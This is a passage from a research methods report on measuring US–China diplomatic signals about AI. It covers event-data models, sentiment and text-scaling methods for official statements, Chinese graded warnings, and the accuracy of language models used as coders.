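P = 1 / (1 + e^−(aₖ + bₖθₜ)).

Here θₜ is the hidden hostility in that month, aₖ reflects how common the event type is overall, and bₖ reflects how closely its frequency follows hostility. A type that occurs mostly in hostile months gets a large bₖ, which serves the same purpose as a Goldstein weight. The model also gives a margin of error for θₜ, which is wide when a month has few events.

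In 2020, Zhanna Terechshenko published a measure of hostility between states that combines machine-coded events with human-coded records of military disputes. It lets the baseline for the machine-coded events change over time and uses the human-coded disputes as a benchmark. This makes growth in news coverage less likely to be mistaken for growth in hostility, a problem that fixed weights cannot solve.

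In *An Ordinal Latent Variable Model of Conflict Intensity*, Niklas Stoehr and colleagues sort individual events into hidden classes of intensity. They order the classes using information that already has an order, such as the number of casualties. An event that killed many people should be in a higher class than one that killed nobody, even if both are coded as "fight".

Chip controls cause no casualties, so a model for AI would need another measure of severity, perhaps the number of companies blacklisted or the value of the trade affected. It would also need far more events than the two governments have produced on AI, so a researcher would have to estimate the model on US–China relations in general and assume the same pattern held for AI.

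The model learns how to weight events from their timing. If AI talks and chip restrictions keep happening in the same months, a model with one hidden dimension may treat both as signs of the same thing and give the talks a hostile weight. Two hidden dimensions, one for cooperation and one for hostility, would help but require even more data.

Network models bring in other countries. Jian, Cao and Ward (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes*, studied about 4.3 million cooperative ICEWS events among 60 large economies from 1995 to 2022. They placed each country on a moving map and modelled the rate of events between countries i and j as

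log λᵢⱼ(t) = βᵢ + βⱼ − dᵢⱼ(t)².

The β terms measure how active each country is overall, and d is the distance between the two on the map. If the squared distance rises by 0.69, the expected number of events halves. The β terms separate overall activity from closeness. The United States and China meet often partly because both meet often with everyone, so a simple count of their meetings would overstate how friendly they are.

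The model is less useful for measuring signals because it leaves out hostile events and pools the two directions between each pair of countries. Jian and colleagues justify the pooling by showing that net imbalances between senders and receivers made up only about 6.6% of the total volume. However, some of that balance probably comes from the coding, since one visit can produce a record for the visitor and another for the host. The model also holds each country's activity level fixed for all 28 years, so a steady rise in reporting on China could look like China moving closer to everyone. A network model could still show whether a drop in US–China cooperation is specific to the two countries or part of a wider trend, which a US–China series alone cannot.

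### Existing measures of US–China relations

Tsinghua University's Institute of International Relations publishes a database that scores China's relations with major powers from reported events. *Modeling U.S. Attitudes Toward China via an Event-Steered Multi-Agent Simulator* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database covers 1950 to 2025 and has monthly updates. The researchers used its scores from 2021 to 2025 as the true record of American attitudes towards China when they tested a simulation of public opinion. The scores are a loose substitute for those attitudes because the database is meant to measure relations between states, and leaders can hold a warm summit while their publics remain hostile.

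John Rogers, Bo Sun and Tony Sun's US–China Tension index measures how much American newspapers cover tension between the two countries, which can differ from how many disputes there are. It also doesn't measure cooperation, so a month of productive AI talks and a month with no talks could get the same score.

Two newer databases, which first circulated in 2025, were built with a language model. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to search the web for consequential events between countries, classify them under CAMEO and give each a Goldstein score. The current version of its database has 373,020 events from 1960 to 2024 and covers relations with 24 major nations. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (Fan, Wo and Xiang, 2026) extended the method to every pair of countries from 1950 onward, for a total of 833,485 events.

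| Measure | What it measures | Frequency | Separates directions | Isolates AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua database | State of the relationship, scored from reported events | Monthly | No | No |
| US–China Tension index | American press coverage of tension | Monthly | No | No |
| Fan | Major events, as a language model scores them | Yearly | No | No |
| Fan and colleagues | The same, for all pairs of countries | Yearly | No | No |

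The monthly measures can help interpret an AI index, though none of these measures can replace one. If the AI index and the Tsinghua score fall together, the cause may be a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan. The cause is more likely to be related to AI if only the AI index falls.

### How a language model scored 2024

Fan and colleagues list the seven events their model recorded between the United States and China in 2024. Schrodt's weights for the same codes show how far the model's scores differ from the fixed scale.

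| Event | Model's score | Schrodt's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Defence chiefs meet in Singapore | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| Maritime military talks resume | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| Secretary of State Antony Blinken visits China | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| US raises tariffs on Chinese goods | −6.5 | −8.0 |
| US sanctions Chinese firms for supporting Russia | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| US blacklists 42 Chinese firms | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| China holds military drills around Taiwan | −8.0 | −7.2 |
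| Mean | −2.43 | −2.83 |

Fan and colleagues allowed limited adjustments for context. Some are sensible: for example, reopening military talks after a two-year break is more significant than a routine consultation. The adjustments change the scores of single events by as much as three points, but they mostly cancel out and shift the mean score by only 0.4.

The omissions are more serious for a study of AI. The table of fifteen US–China events includes four from 2024, none of which is among the model's seven events: the Geneva talks, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the limits on high-bandwidth memory and China's mineral export ban. The model searched for the major events of the whole relationship, and AI diplomacy apparently wasn't major enough to be included. Filtering the finished database for AI would therefore not recover it.

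To turn a year's events into a score, Fan and colleagues divide the mean by 10, which makes 2024 about −0.24. They then blend it with the past:

Sₜ = (1 − φₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + φₜS̃ₜ, where φₜ = nₜ/Nₜ and Nₜ = 0.7Nₜ₋₁ + nₜ.

S̃ₜ is the score from this year's events alone, nₜ is the number of events this year, and Nₜ is a running total in which older events lose 30% of their weight each year. If a pair always has seven events a year, Nₜ settles at about 23 and the current year gets a weight of 30%. If the next year has 20 events, that year gets a weight of about 55%. When a year has no events, the score shrinks by 30% towards zero.

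Blending past events into each score works well for describing a long relationship, since an invasion or a peace treaty matters for years, but it would distort a test of what happens after a threat. The weight on past events takes about two years to halve, and the series of official AI talks is only two and a half years old. Each week's score would mostly reflect earlier weeks, so the effect of a threat would look too small at first and then seem to last far longer than it did. A test of this kind should use the unblended scores.

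Fan compared four datasets on 2,038 developments, such as wars, sanctions and alliances, that outside sources had documented between 1995 and 2018. In a separate comparison, Fan used the same country pairs and years for each dataset and measured how far its yearly mean fell during documented conflict.

| Dataset | Average events in a year with a documented development | Recorded an event in the right direction | Change in mean score during conflict |
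|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | 3.0 | 92% | −1.47 |
| ICEWS | 371.7 | 87% | −0.48 |
| GDELT | 4,083.0 | 97% | −0.12 |
| Phoenix, another machine-coded dataset | 61.3 | 79% | −0.30 |

GDELT nearly always had a record in the right direction, but its mean score hardly moved because thousands of routine reports diluted the important ones. Averaging every GDELT record about the United States and China on AI would cause the same problem. A better method would be to select consequential events using a written rule and average only those.

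A language model can also interpret events that involve third parties. Fan's model treated American military aid to Ukraine as a hostile act toward Russia. It could likewise record the blacklisting of Southeast Asian chip firms as an American act toward China.

### The danger of hindsight

In Fan's study, trained coders checked 856 of the model's events, and only three were invented. The coders had already compiled their own lists of events without seeing the model's. Their yearly scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's, slightly higher than the 0.76 between one coder and another. When a coder and the model had found the same event, their scores for it had a correlation of 0.92, so most of the disagreement seems to come from which events they included.

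Hindsight can also do the most damage there. A model that searches the web in late 2026 for the important events of 2024 finds accounts by people who know what happened next. Suppose the two governments had exchanged ten threats over AI and talks had stalled after five of them, a true rate of 50%. If the model found all five threats that preceded a stall but only two of the other five, the rate in its database would be five out of seven, or 71%. Threats would look more harmful than they were because later accounts had left out most of the harmless ones. The human audit can't rule this out, since the coders also worked from today's accounts.

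Fan tested whether hindsight had affected the index by rebuilding it from formal acts alone, such as agreements, sanctions, state visits and uses of force. Governments make these decisions publicly on a known date, so they are on record whatever happens later. Formal acts made up 35% of the events, and the new index correlated at 0.81 with the original. The estimated link with economic growth, the subject of Fan's study, barely changed. It also barely changed when Fan gave every formal act the median score for its code to remove the model's judgement of intensity.

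This is good evidence that hindsight did not create the link with growth, but the same remedy would not work in a study of threats, because limiting the data to Fan's list of formal acts would remove all the threats. A researcher instead has to read dated transcripts and official statements from the whole period and record every threat that meets a fixed definition, including forgotten ones.

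## Scoring official statements by their words

Event data omit most of what governments say, so a mild complaint about chip controls counts the same as a furious one. Researchers can recover some of the difference by scoring the wording of official statements. The scores depend heavily on which texts researchers collect, so it makes sense to plan the corpus (the collection of texts) before choosing a scoring method.

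### Whose words count

Some official statements carry far more authority than others. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, ranks the main kinds of Chinese statement by authority. People's Daily is the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee.

| Rank | Leaders | Official protests | People's Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
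| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Government statement | Editorial |
| Second | Politburo member or vice-premier | Foreign ministry statement | Commentator article |
| Third | Head of a Central Committee department, or minister | Foreign ministry spokesperson's statement | Observer article |
| Fourth | Provincial party chief or governor | Comment at a foreign ministry briefing | Other semi-official commentary |

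In Godwin and Miller's ranking, Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI has the highest rank. Mao Ning's criticism of "small circles" has the lowest rank in its column if she made it at a routine briefing. China Daily's editorial accusing Washington of contradicting itself has no rank, because Godwin and Miller count only People's Daily as an authoritative newspaper on international disputes. They also advise caution with leaders' remarks in foreign media, since Beijing has not checked the wording or the translation.

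The table leaves out China's commerce ministry, which matters a great deal for chips. Godwin and Miller note that Beijing often replies through the foreign body's Chinese counterpart, as when a committee of China's legislature protests against a resolution in Congress. The commerce ministry is therefore likely to reply to a rule from the US Commerce Department, and a researcher should rank that reply alongside the foreign ministry's.

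The main risk in scoring American statements is counting those made by people who can't commit the government. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". A single legislator doesn't set the government's policy, so the remark is not a signal as defined here. Legislators' statements belong in a separate series, if they are scored at all.

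Collecting the texts can be difficult because official websites don't always keep old ones. Mochtak and Turcsanyi (2021) collected 22,946 pairs of questions and answers from the Chinese foreign ministry's press conferences between 2002 and 2020 for *Studying Chinese Foreign Policy Narratives*. The ministry's website showed only about two years of transcripts at the time, so they recovered older ones from the Internet Archive. If the website still works that way, the briefings from the week of the Geneva talks have already disappeared from it. Saving each text on the day it appears would prevent such gaps.

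Questions and answers in the transcripts need separate fields, because otherwise a journalist's question about "threats" and "sabotage" would make the ministry's answer look hostile. The ministry also edits its transcripts and sometimes leaves exchanges out. The edited transcripts are acceptable for a study of signals, because they contain what the ministry wanted foreigners to read, but they are a poor guide to what Chinese officials believe.

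### Why each genre needs its own series

Readouts are polite by convention, since both governments usually want a meeting to look worthwhile. At briefings, journalists choose many of the subjects and tend to ask about disputes. Leaders' speeches are often meant for a domestic audience, and newspaper commentaries argue a case. If a researcher averages the scores of all these documents, a change in the mix of documents can look like a change in policy.

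Mochtak and Turcsanyi found that the ministry increased its press conferences from about two a week to more than four. Suppose readouts always score +0.6 and briefings −0.2.

| Week | Readouts | Briefings | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2 | 2 | +0.20 |
| Later | 2 | 4 | +0.07 |

The average falls by two-thirds even though nobody has changed how they speak. Separate series for readouts and briefings would both stay flat. A researcher who needs a single number can average the scores within each genre, then combine those averages with fixed weights. With equal weights, both weeks score +0.20.

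The same thing can happen within one genre. Mochtak and Turcsanyi measured average tone per sentence so that the larger amount of text from recent years would not distort the comparison. This corrects for the amount of text but not for changes in its subjects. If journalists used the extra briefings to ask more about Hong Kong and less about trade, the average would fall even if the ministry discussed each subject in the same tone as before.

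Newspapers also change how many articles they publish. Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, found that the share of People's Daily articles on the front page fell from 52% in one quarter of 1946 to 5.8% in one quarter of 2010, mostly because the paper published many more articles. Anyone who tracked the share of stories about America that made the front page would have seen it fall even if the editors considered the United States just as important as before.

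Comparing the two governments also requires the same kind of statement from each. *When Words Move Money* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the tone of official language about war and security, using press conferences for China and press statements for the United States. A gap between the two countries' scores could partly reflect the difference between answering questions and issuing prepared text. Comparing changes over time within each country's scores is safer.

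### Counting friendly and hostile words

The simplest scoring method uses a dictionary of words that people have marked as positive or negative. If a text has P positive words, N negative words and T words in total, a common score is (P − N)/T. Here are two invented sentences:

- "Both sides will work to prevent AI attacks, accidents and war."
- "Our friends would be wise to keep their data centres safe."

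Suppose the dictionary lists "attacks", "accidents" and "war" as negative, and "friends", "wise" and "safe" as positive. Each sentence has 11 words, so the first scores −3/11, or −0.27, and the second scores +0.27.

Neither score matches the speaker's stance. The first sentence offers cooperation on a grim subject. The second is a veiled threat if it comes from a government that has talked about sabotage. A rule that reverses the scores of words after "prevent" would correct the first score, but no rule of that kind would correct the second, because the second sentence contains no hostile words.

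Scoring by words is especially likely to mistake cooperation for hostility in AI diplomacy, because so much of it is about preventing disasters. A detailed agreement on AI accidents would probably score as more hostile than a vague one on "mutual benefit". Newspaper indices have a similar problem. In *AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong score articles for geopolitical risk and specify a zero for obituaries and articles about films, books or anniversaries, whereas a simple count would include every mention of "war".

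Dictionaries do better at measuring broad trends. Mochtak and Turcsanyi applied one with 11,710 entries, adjusted for negation and emphasis, to the ministry's answers that mentioned the United States. The yearly average score peaked in 2011, fell under Xi, and reached its lowest point after 2018, which is roughly how most specialists would describe relations. However, the score included every answer that named the United States or its leaders, so an answer that named either while deploring a North Korean missile test could lower the score for tone towards Washington.

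Studies of the same ministry give different dates for when its language hardened. Lim, Ito and Zhang (2025), in *Unpacking China's Wolf Warrior Diplomacy*, used a general sentiment dictionary to measure its tone towards members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. They found that the tone hardened in July 2019 and softened slightly after September 2022. They also describe a study by Yaoyao Dai and Luwei Rose Luqiu that found a sharp rise in hostile answers from 2018. CEIAS's *Chinese diplomats more positive about the US in 2021* reports that the tone towards the United States improved well before the softening that Lim and colleagues found.

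These results can all be true, because the studies cover different countries and define hostility differently. But a researcher looking for the cause of the hardening would investigate different events depending on whether they date it to 2011, 2018 or 2019. Testing whether a threat came before or after a change in tone requires much more precise dates than these methods seem to provide.

Tone can also change for reasons unrelated to the other country. Lim and colleagues thought the most likely cause was tighter Communist Party control of the ministry, which gained a new Party secretary in January 2019, though they did not claim to have proved this. If they are right, a personnel change could make Chinese statements on AI harsher even if China's position on AI talks stayed the same.

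### Placing texts on a scale

General dictionaries contain words that somebody chose for other purposes. Several methods instead learn from the corpus which words matter.

Wordscores, which Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry introduced in 2003, starts from reference texts whose positions the researcher sets in advance. Suppose a friendly foreign ministry statement gets +1 and an angry one gets −1, and "dialogue" makes up four of every 1,000 words in the first and one of every 1,000 in the second. If both texts are equally likely, there is an 80% chance that an occurrence of "dialogue" came from the friendly text, so the word's score is 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6. A new text's score is the average score of its words, leaving out any that appear in neither reference text.

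Common words such as "the" score near zero and pull every new text towards the middle, so researchers usually spread the scores back out afterwards. A more serious problem is that the method counts every difference in wording between the reference texts as a difference in friendliness, even when it is irrelevant. If the friendly American text came from September 2026 and the angry one from 2024, the official name "super intelligence" would count as friendly vocabulary. Any later American text would then score as friendlier for using that name, even if it defended new chip controls. The reference texts should therefore come from the same office, genre and period.

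Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch introduced in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that the number of times word j appears in document i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an expected value λᵢⱼ:

log λᵢⱼ = αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼθᵢ.

The term αᵢ adjusts for the document's length, and ψⱼ for how common the word is overall. The document's position on the scale is θᵢ, and βⱼ measures how strongly the use of the word changes with that position. If "guardrails" has a β of 0.5, moving a document up the scale by one unit multiplies the expected number of uses by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If "blacklist" has a β of −0.5, the same move multiplies its expected uses by about 0.61.

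The computer starts with rough guesses for the word values and the documents' positions. It holds the word values fixed while it estimates the positions, then holds the positions fixed while it estimates the word values, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The researcher has to choose which end of the scale is positive and set its units, usually by giving the positions (θ) a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

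The scale reflects whatever difference best explains how word use varies across the documents, which may not be hostility, since nothing in the equation refers to it. If the documents mix readouts and briefings, the difference would probably be genre. In American texts from 2024 to 2026, it could be the switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence". Before naming the scale, a researcher should read the words with the largest positive and negative β values and the documents at each end. Chinese and English texts need separate models because they share almost no words.

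Latent Semantic Scaling, which Kohei Watanabe developed, gives the computer a few seed words to fix the meaning of the scale. A researcher might choose "cooperation" and "dialogue" as friendly seeds (+1) and "threat" and "retaliation" as hostile ones (−1). The method has three further steps:

1. The computer represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.
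2. It scores every other word by its similarity to the seeds. If a word's average similarity is 0.6 to the friendly seeds and 0.1 to the hostile ones, its score is (0.6 − 0.1)/2 = +0.25.
3. It scores each text by averaging the scores of its words.

Scoring words by how similar their vectors are to those of seed words takes little work, and it can pick up relevant words that no general dictionary contains. But words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. "Welcome" and "oppose" can both come before "the new export rules", so their vectors may be similar. Changing a seed word can also change the results, which is a reason to repeat the analysis with different seeds.

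Lim and colleagues describe a study by Samuel Brazys, Alexander Dukalskis and Stefan Müller of whether Chinese diplomats' tweets changed in tone after Xi told the Politburo in May 2021 that China should present a more "lovable" image abroad. The three researchers scored tweets from January to October of that year and compared the change in OECD countries with the change elsewhere. Tweets in OECD countries became only slightly milder. The comparison group is the most useful part of the design because it helps separate the effect of Xi's instruction from anything that affected all the diplomats at once.

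The best-known long series of this kind measures how threatening other countries appeared to the United States from 1861 to 2017. *The geopolitical threat index* (Trubowitz and Watanabe, 2021) built it by applying semi-supervised models, the family that includes Latent Semantic Scaling, to New York Times news summaries. The index matched the periods that historians consider high or low in threat, and it identified the countries that had endangered American security at different times.

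That is good evidence that word patterns can track threat over decades, but an index could match the Cold War and still be wrong about most individual weeks. This index also uses a newspaper to measure how Americans saw other countries. It can't show what Washington told Beijing, and a newspaper may describe a rival as threatening when the rival's government has said nothing.

### Training a classifier

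Supervised classifiers learn from labelled examples, as POLECAT's do, but here the labels might be "hostile" and "not hostile" instead of types of event. The researcher tests the classifier on labelled texts that were not used in training, then uses it to label the rest. Dai and Luqiu applied this method to the Chinese foreign ministry's press conferences and found that the proportion of hostile sentences varied by topic, so the general tone of a briefing is a weak indicator of its tone on AI.

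This approach measures stance more directly than the others if the people labelling the texts judge stance rather than tone. It could learn to classify "small circles" as a criticism. The main drawback is again the amount of labelling, which language models can reduce, though they introduce new errors.

Chan and Zhong used a classifier in an unusual way to build their Policy Change Index. They collected 1.9 million People's Daily articles and trained a program to predict which ones appeared on the front page, using five years of articles at a time. They then tested it on articles from the following quarter. If it did much better or worse than on articles from the five years themselves, the editors' priorities had probably changed. The formula is

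PCI = |F1 for the five years − F1 for the new quarter|,

where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Simple accuracy would be misleading because only 12% of articles were on the front page, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 88% of the time.

Suppose AI articles had rarely made the front page for five years, and then many did. The program would wrongly predict that they ran on the inside pages. If its F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.60, the index would be 0.15. Someone would then have to read the misclassified articles to learn that the new priority was AI.

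The index rose months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the economic reforms of 1978, the faster reforms of 1993 and the slowdown in reform around 2005. It did not predict the Cultural Revolution or the stimulus package of 2008, and it missed the halt to reform after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 entirely. Chan and Zhong explain that Mao planned the Cultural Revolution in secret, that the stimulus responded to a sudden crisis, and that the government did not want to discuss Tiananmen.

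These successes are a little less impressive than they sound because Chan and Zhong built the index after the events. Their word vectors also came from articles published up to 2017, so the model for the 1950s contained some information from later decades. For AI signalling, the larger limitation is that the index measures changes in priorities, not hostility. A campaign for AI cooperation with Washington and a campaign against American chip controls could produce the same rise. The index is also quarterly, so it has only 11 values between the Geneva talks and the Shenzhen meeting.

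### China's graded warnings

Godwin and Miller looked for set phrases that Chinese officials had used before military action, and noted the rank of the source each time. They paid little attention to general tone. From least to most threatening, the phrases include "playing with fire", "cannot stand idly by" and "China's forbearance has limits". Their clearest case is the border dispute with Vietnam.

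| Date | Source | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 1978 | Regional officials | Protest over a border incident |
| 7 November | Foreign ministry | China's restraint is not "weakness and submissiveness" |
| 10 November | People's Daily editorial | Vietnam should not "turn a deaf ear to China's warnings" |
| 13 December | Foreign ministry | There is "a limit to China's forbearance" |
| 25 December | People's Daily editorial | "Don't complain later" about a lack of clear warning |
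| 17 February 1979 | Chinese government | China is "forced to counterattack"; the invasion begins |

Godwin and Miller interpret the November editorial as an implicit warning that China was ready to use force, and the December one as a sign that it had decided to do so. China invaded 54 days later. A sentiment dictionary would probably have rated all of these texts as very negative and missed most of the escalation. "Restraint" and "forbearance" might even have counted as positive.

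The same words mean less from a junior source. Godwin and Miller found that many of the phrases also appear in ordinary Chinese commentary, and concluded that the authority of the source matters more than the theme. A phrase-based measure should therefore record both the phrase and the speaker's rank. American warnings also escalate in steps, from "no option has been taken off the table" to "no other option but military force".

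Godwin and Miller chose crises as their cases, so the cases can't show how often China uses the phrases without acting on them. Their four Taiwan cases suggest that this is common. In 1999, after Taiwan's president described relations with the mainland as "state-to-state", Chinese warnings were sharper than in any other crisis since the Cold War. People's Daily revived the "observer" article, which it had not used since the 1960s. The warnings dropped off after 16 September, and China did not attack. The threats may have worked, or Beijing may never have intended to carry them out.

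Warnings can also lose value when repeated. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) calls the language of Beijing's "stern warnings" to Washington "almost ritualistic". In *China's Red Line Inflation Problem*, Roach complains that Xi has become too fond of red lines and lists four that Xi gave Biden in 2022. One was China's right to development, which Beijing could easily invoke against chip controls.

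A researcher can allow for repetition by measuring how rare a phrase is. If a phrase appears in a share p of past statements from the same office, its information content is −log₂ p bits. A phrase that appears in half of the statements carries 1 bit, and one that appears in 1 of every 64 carries 6 bits. The calculation should use only earlier statements, since including later ones would introduce hindsight. Officials and coders should closely read statements that contain rare phrases, although rarity doesn't prove sincerity.

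Most of Godwin and Miller's phrases concern military force, so they may never appear in a dispute over chips. An AI study would need its own list of phrases, drawn from older trade and technology disputes and fixed before anyone reads the AI statements.

### Studies of official language on AI

Recent work on American and Chinese AI rhetoric includes close reading and argument, but it is unclear whether anyone has published a series of scores for the two governments' statements on AI. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), researchers fluent in both languages read official documents in the original to find common ground. For example, Biden's 2023 executive order called for ways to test AI systems before deployment, and a Communist Party resolution called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety.

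This kind of overlap helps diplomats choose an agenda, but neither document was addressed to the other government, and a scoring program could wrongly count the two as an exchange of cooperative signals. The corpus should therefore record each document's addressee, and the main series should exclude domestic policy documents.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the narrative of a US–China race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". A corpus could test part of this claim by comparing how often each government describes AI as a race within each genre. The comparison would leave out companies and commentators, which "US-associated actors" can include. The same work notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which fits poorly with the idea that it is racing.

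Yang and colleagues offer the closest existing series. They used a language model to score both governments' statements from 2010 to September 2025, on a scale from −3 to +3 for China. They left out statements about technology unless officials tied it to security. The series would therefore include an American statement calling chip sales a security threat but omit a Chinese reply that the restrictions were unfair trade.

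The Chinese and American series are barely correlated (0.09). Yang and colleagues explain that Chinese statements about war mostly concern East Asia, while American ones more often concern the Middle East and Russia. A government's overall tone is therefore a poor measure of its tone towards one rival. An AI index should score only passages about both AI and the other country.

### What statements add to event data, and what they miss

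Official statements avoid some of the worst errors in event data. The speaker is known, so software is less likely to confuse the sender with the target than it is in news reports. Each statement has an original text, which removes most duplicates. Regular briefings also produce text in quiet weeks, when newspapers may report nothing.

Statements may also give earlier warning. Yang and colleagues compared a 30-day average of China's tone on war with a newspaper-based index of geopolitical risk for China. Past tone helped predict the index in models that used at least seven days of history, but the index did not help predict tone. Officials may have known about a dispute before journalists did, so this doesn't mean that the statements caused the risk.

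The most important limitation of scoring statements by their words is that it can miss the importance of actions. Governments often write their harshest measures in neutral language. A licensing rule is full of definitions and technical thresholds, so a sentiment dictionary would score it near zero. The remote-access rule of November 2026 would barely affect that month's score, while the warm readout from Shenzhen three days after the rule was filed would make the month look friendly. This is another reason to record actions separately.

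Statements also leave out anything a government prefers not to mention. Zhong, in an article for the Mercatus Center, points out that People's Daily mentioned the United States more often after China joined the World Trade Organization and less often under Xi. Zhong considers the decline a bad sign. Average tone would not show it, because the remaining mentions could be polite. As with event scores, each week's average should appear beside the number of statements. A week in which officials held their usual briefings but said nothing about AI should count as silence, not as missing data.

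## Using language models as coders

A language model can apply a written definition of a threat to a statement, whereas a dictionary can only count the word "threat". It also needs far fewer labelled examples than a classifier trained from scratch. But a model returns a plausible label for every text, even when the label does not fit the definition. Researchers therefore have to compare its labels with human coding and correct their results for the errors that remain.

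### From codebook to final estimate

Coding starts with a codebook, which sets out the categories and the rules for assigning them. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) recommend a format that both people and models can use. The entry below is an invented example for statements on AI.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | THREATEN |
| Definition | A government warns that it will harm the other country's AI projects or its access to AI technology. |
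| Clarification | Include conditional warnings. |
| Negative clarification | Exclude restrictions already in force and descriptions of AI itself as a threat. |
| Positive example | "If this rule takes effect, we will respond in kind." |
| Negative example | "Uncontrolled AI threatens both our countries." |

The prompt contains the whole codebook, the text to code, the names of the sender and recipient, and a reminder to answer with one of the listed labels. Halterman and Keith found that asking about one category at a time was no more accurate than including the whole codebook. They suggest that the prompt needs to include the alternatives. If it omits the category for drone strikes, for example, the model might label a drone strike an assassination.

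A pilot on a few dozen texts shows where the codebook is unclear. Some checks need no hand coding. For example, Halterman and Keith gave four models definitions copied word for word from the codebook and checked whether each model returned the matching labels. The researchers dropped one model because it did so badly on this and similar checks.

Next, trained people code a random sample of the whole corpus without seeing the model's labels. This gold-standard sample should leave out the pilot texts, because the researcher has already adjusted the prompt to suit them.

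Researchers should code the whole series with one version of one model, using the same prompt and settings. Companies update and retire commercial models, and a change of version partway through could look like a change in diplomacy. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. If they use a commercial model and the version changes, they should recode the whole series.

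Researchers should also choose the model and prompt before seeing any results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested 18 models on 37 coding tasks. In 94.4% of the cases where no real effect existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. A researcher who tried several combinations and kept the most interesting result could wrongly conclude that threats harm talks, or that they help.

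### How much a fuller codebook helps

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, measured how much guidance a model needs. They had four small open models sort 1,033 texts, each with a marked sender and recipient, into 15 PLOVER categories. One condition gave the models only the category names, another added short definitions, and the fullest codebook also included worked examples and rules for separating similar categories.

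The table gives the average macro-F1, which counts rare categories as much as common ones.

| Distinction | Names only | Fullest codebook | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation or conflict | 0.893 | 0.914 | 0.021 |
| Four quad classes | 0.597 | 0.808 | 0.211 |
| 15 PLOVER categories | 0.457 | 0.633 | 0.176 |

Even without definitions, the models were good at telling cooperation from conflict, so they need little guidance to code events for an index that scores each one as +1 or −1. They need more guidance to separate words from deeds. Short definitions alone raised the quad-class score to about 0.78.

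He and colleagues use a hunger strike to illustrate the difficulty. Announcing one counts as a threat, holding it as a protest, and ending it as yielding. These three events belong to different quad classes, though reports of them would share most of their words. Chip restrictions pose the same problem.

A study of threats needs the fine categories, but a score of 0.633 is too low to rely on the model alone. Since threats about AI are rare, people can read every text that the model labels a threat.

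The four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier. He and colleagues compare them with one larger model, GPT-4, which scored 0.767 on the quad classes in an earlier study. Gemma 2, one of the four, scored 0.784 when it had short definitions and chose a quad class directly. A specialised system with handwritten rules for tense and negation scored 0.824 on the 15 categories, well above any of the small models.

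The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better, but their scores on this benchmark don't seem to be public. Anyone using one of these models should therefore repeat these tests on their own texts.

### Whether models follow the codebook

A model may score well without applying the codebook's rules. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook, 21.2% of the answers changed on a subset of 312 texts, although every definition stayed the same. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the reversal corrected about as many answers as it made wrong.

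In a month with ten AI events, about two would get a different category, and one of those might be the threat under study. Coarser categories reduce the problem but don't remove it. In a separate test where the only categories were cooperation and conflict, reversing the order of the codebook still changed 13.6% of answers. A sensible precaution is to run the codebook in several orders and send any text whose label changes to a human coder.

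He and colleagues also attached the category names to the wrong definitions. For example, they gave the definition of a protest the name MOBILIZE, so a model following the codebook should have answered MOBILIZE for a protest. The average F1 was only 0.081 with the fullest codebook. This score may exaggerate how poorly models follow a codebook, because other parts of the prompt still used the old names, which contradicted the new ones.

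Halterman and Keith tested whether models follow a codebook by adding a rule that a category did not apply if the text discussed an elephant, and adding a sentence about elephants to some texts. A model following the codebook would reject the category only when both the rule and the elephant were present. The two small models they tested did poorly. One of them also labelled a text RALLY because its first sentence contained that word, even though the text fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

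Relying on a category's name is especially risky when a model codes texts on AI. Like a sentiment dictionary, the model could mistake a joint warning about dangerous AI for a threat by one government against the other. The gold-standard sample should include enough such warnings to show how often this happens. A more specific label, such as WARNS_OF_RETALIATION, may also reduce these errors.

Further training can improve a model's coding. Halterman and Keith raised one model's F1 from 0.53 to 0.82 on reports of political violence in Pakistan by training it on about 21,000 hand-coded examples. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the first tenth of the examples, but even that many, about 2,000, is a lot to hand-code for a project on US–China AI diplomacy.

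### The Five Eyes study and the stage of a policy

Asking the model for less at once can also improve the labels. *MDAF* tested this on official texts about China from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The team collected 38,651 government web pages from January 2009 to February 2025, kept the 11,142 with relevant content, and divided them into 24,848 passages that mentioned China.

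A language model identified each policy statement or action in a passage, along with its sender and recipient, then filled in seven fields for each one. As a check, three doctoral students independently coded 356 of these units. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The team compared a single prompt covering all fields with a procedure that handled each field separately. For the harder fields, the model first explained its judgement in prose, and a second request turned the explanation into a label. For attitude, the model considered each of the five classes in turn before choosing a more detailed category.

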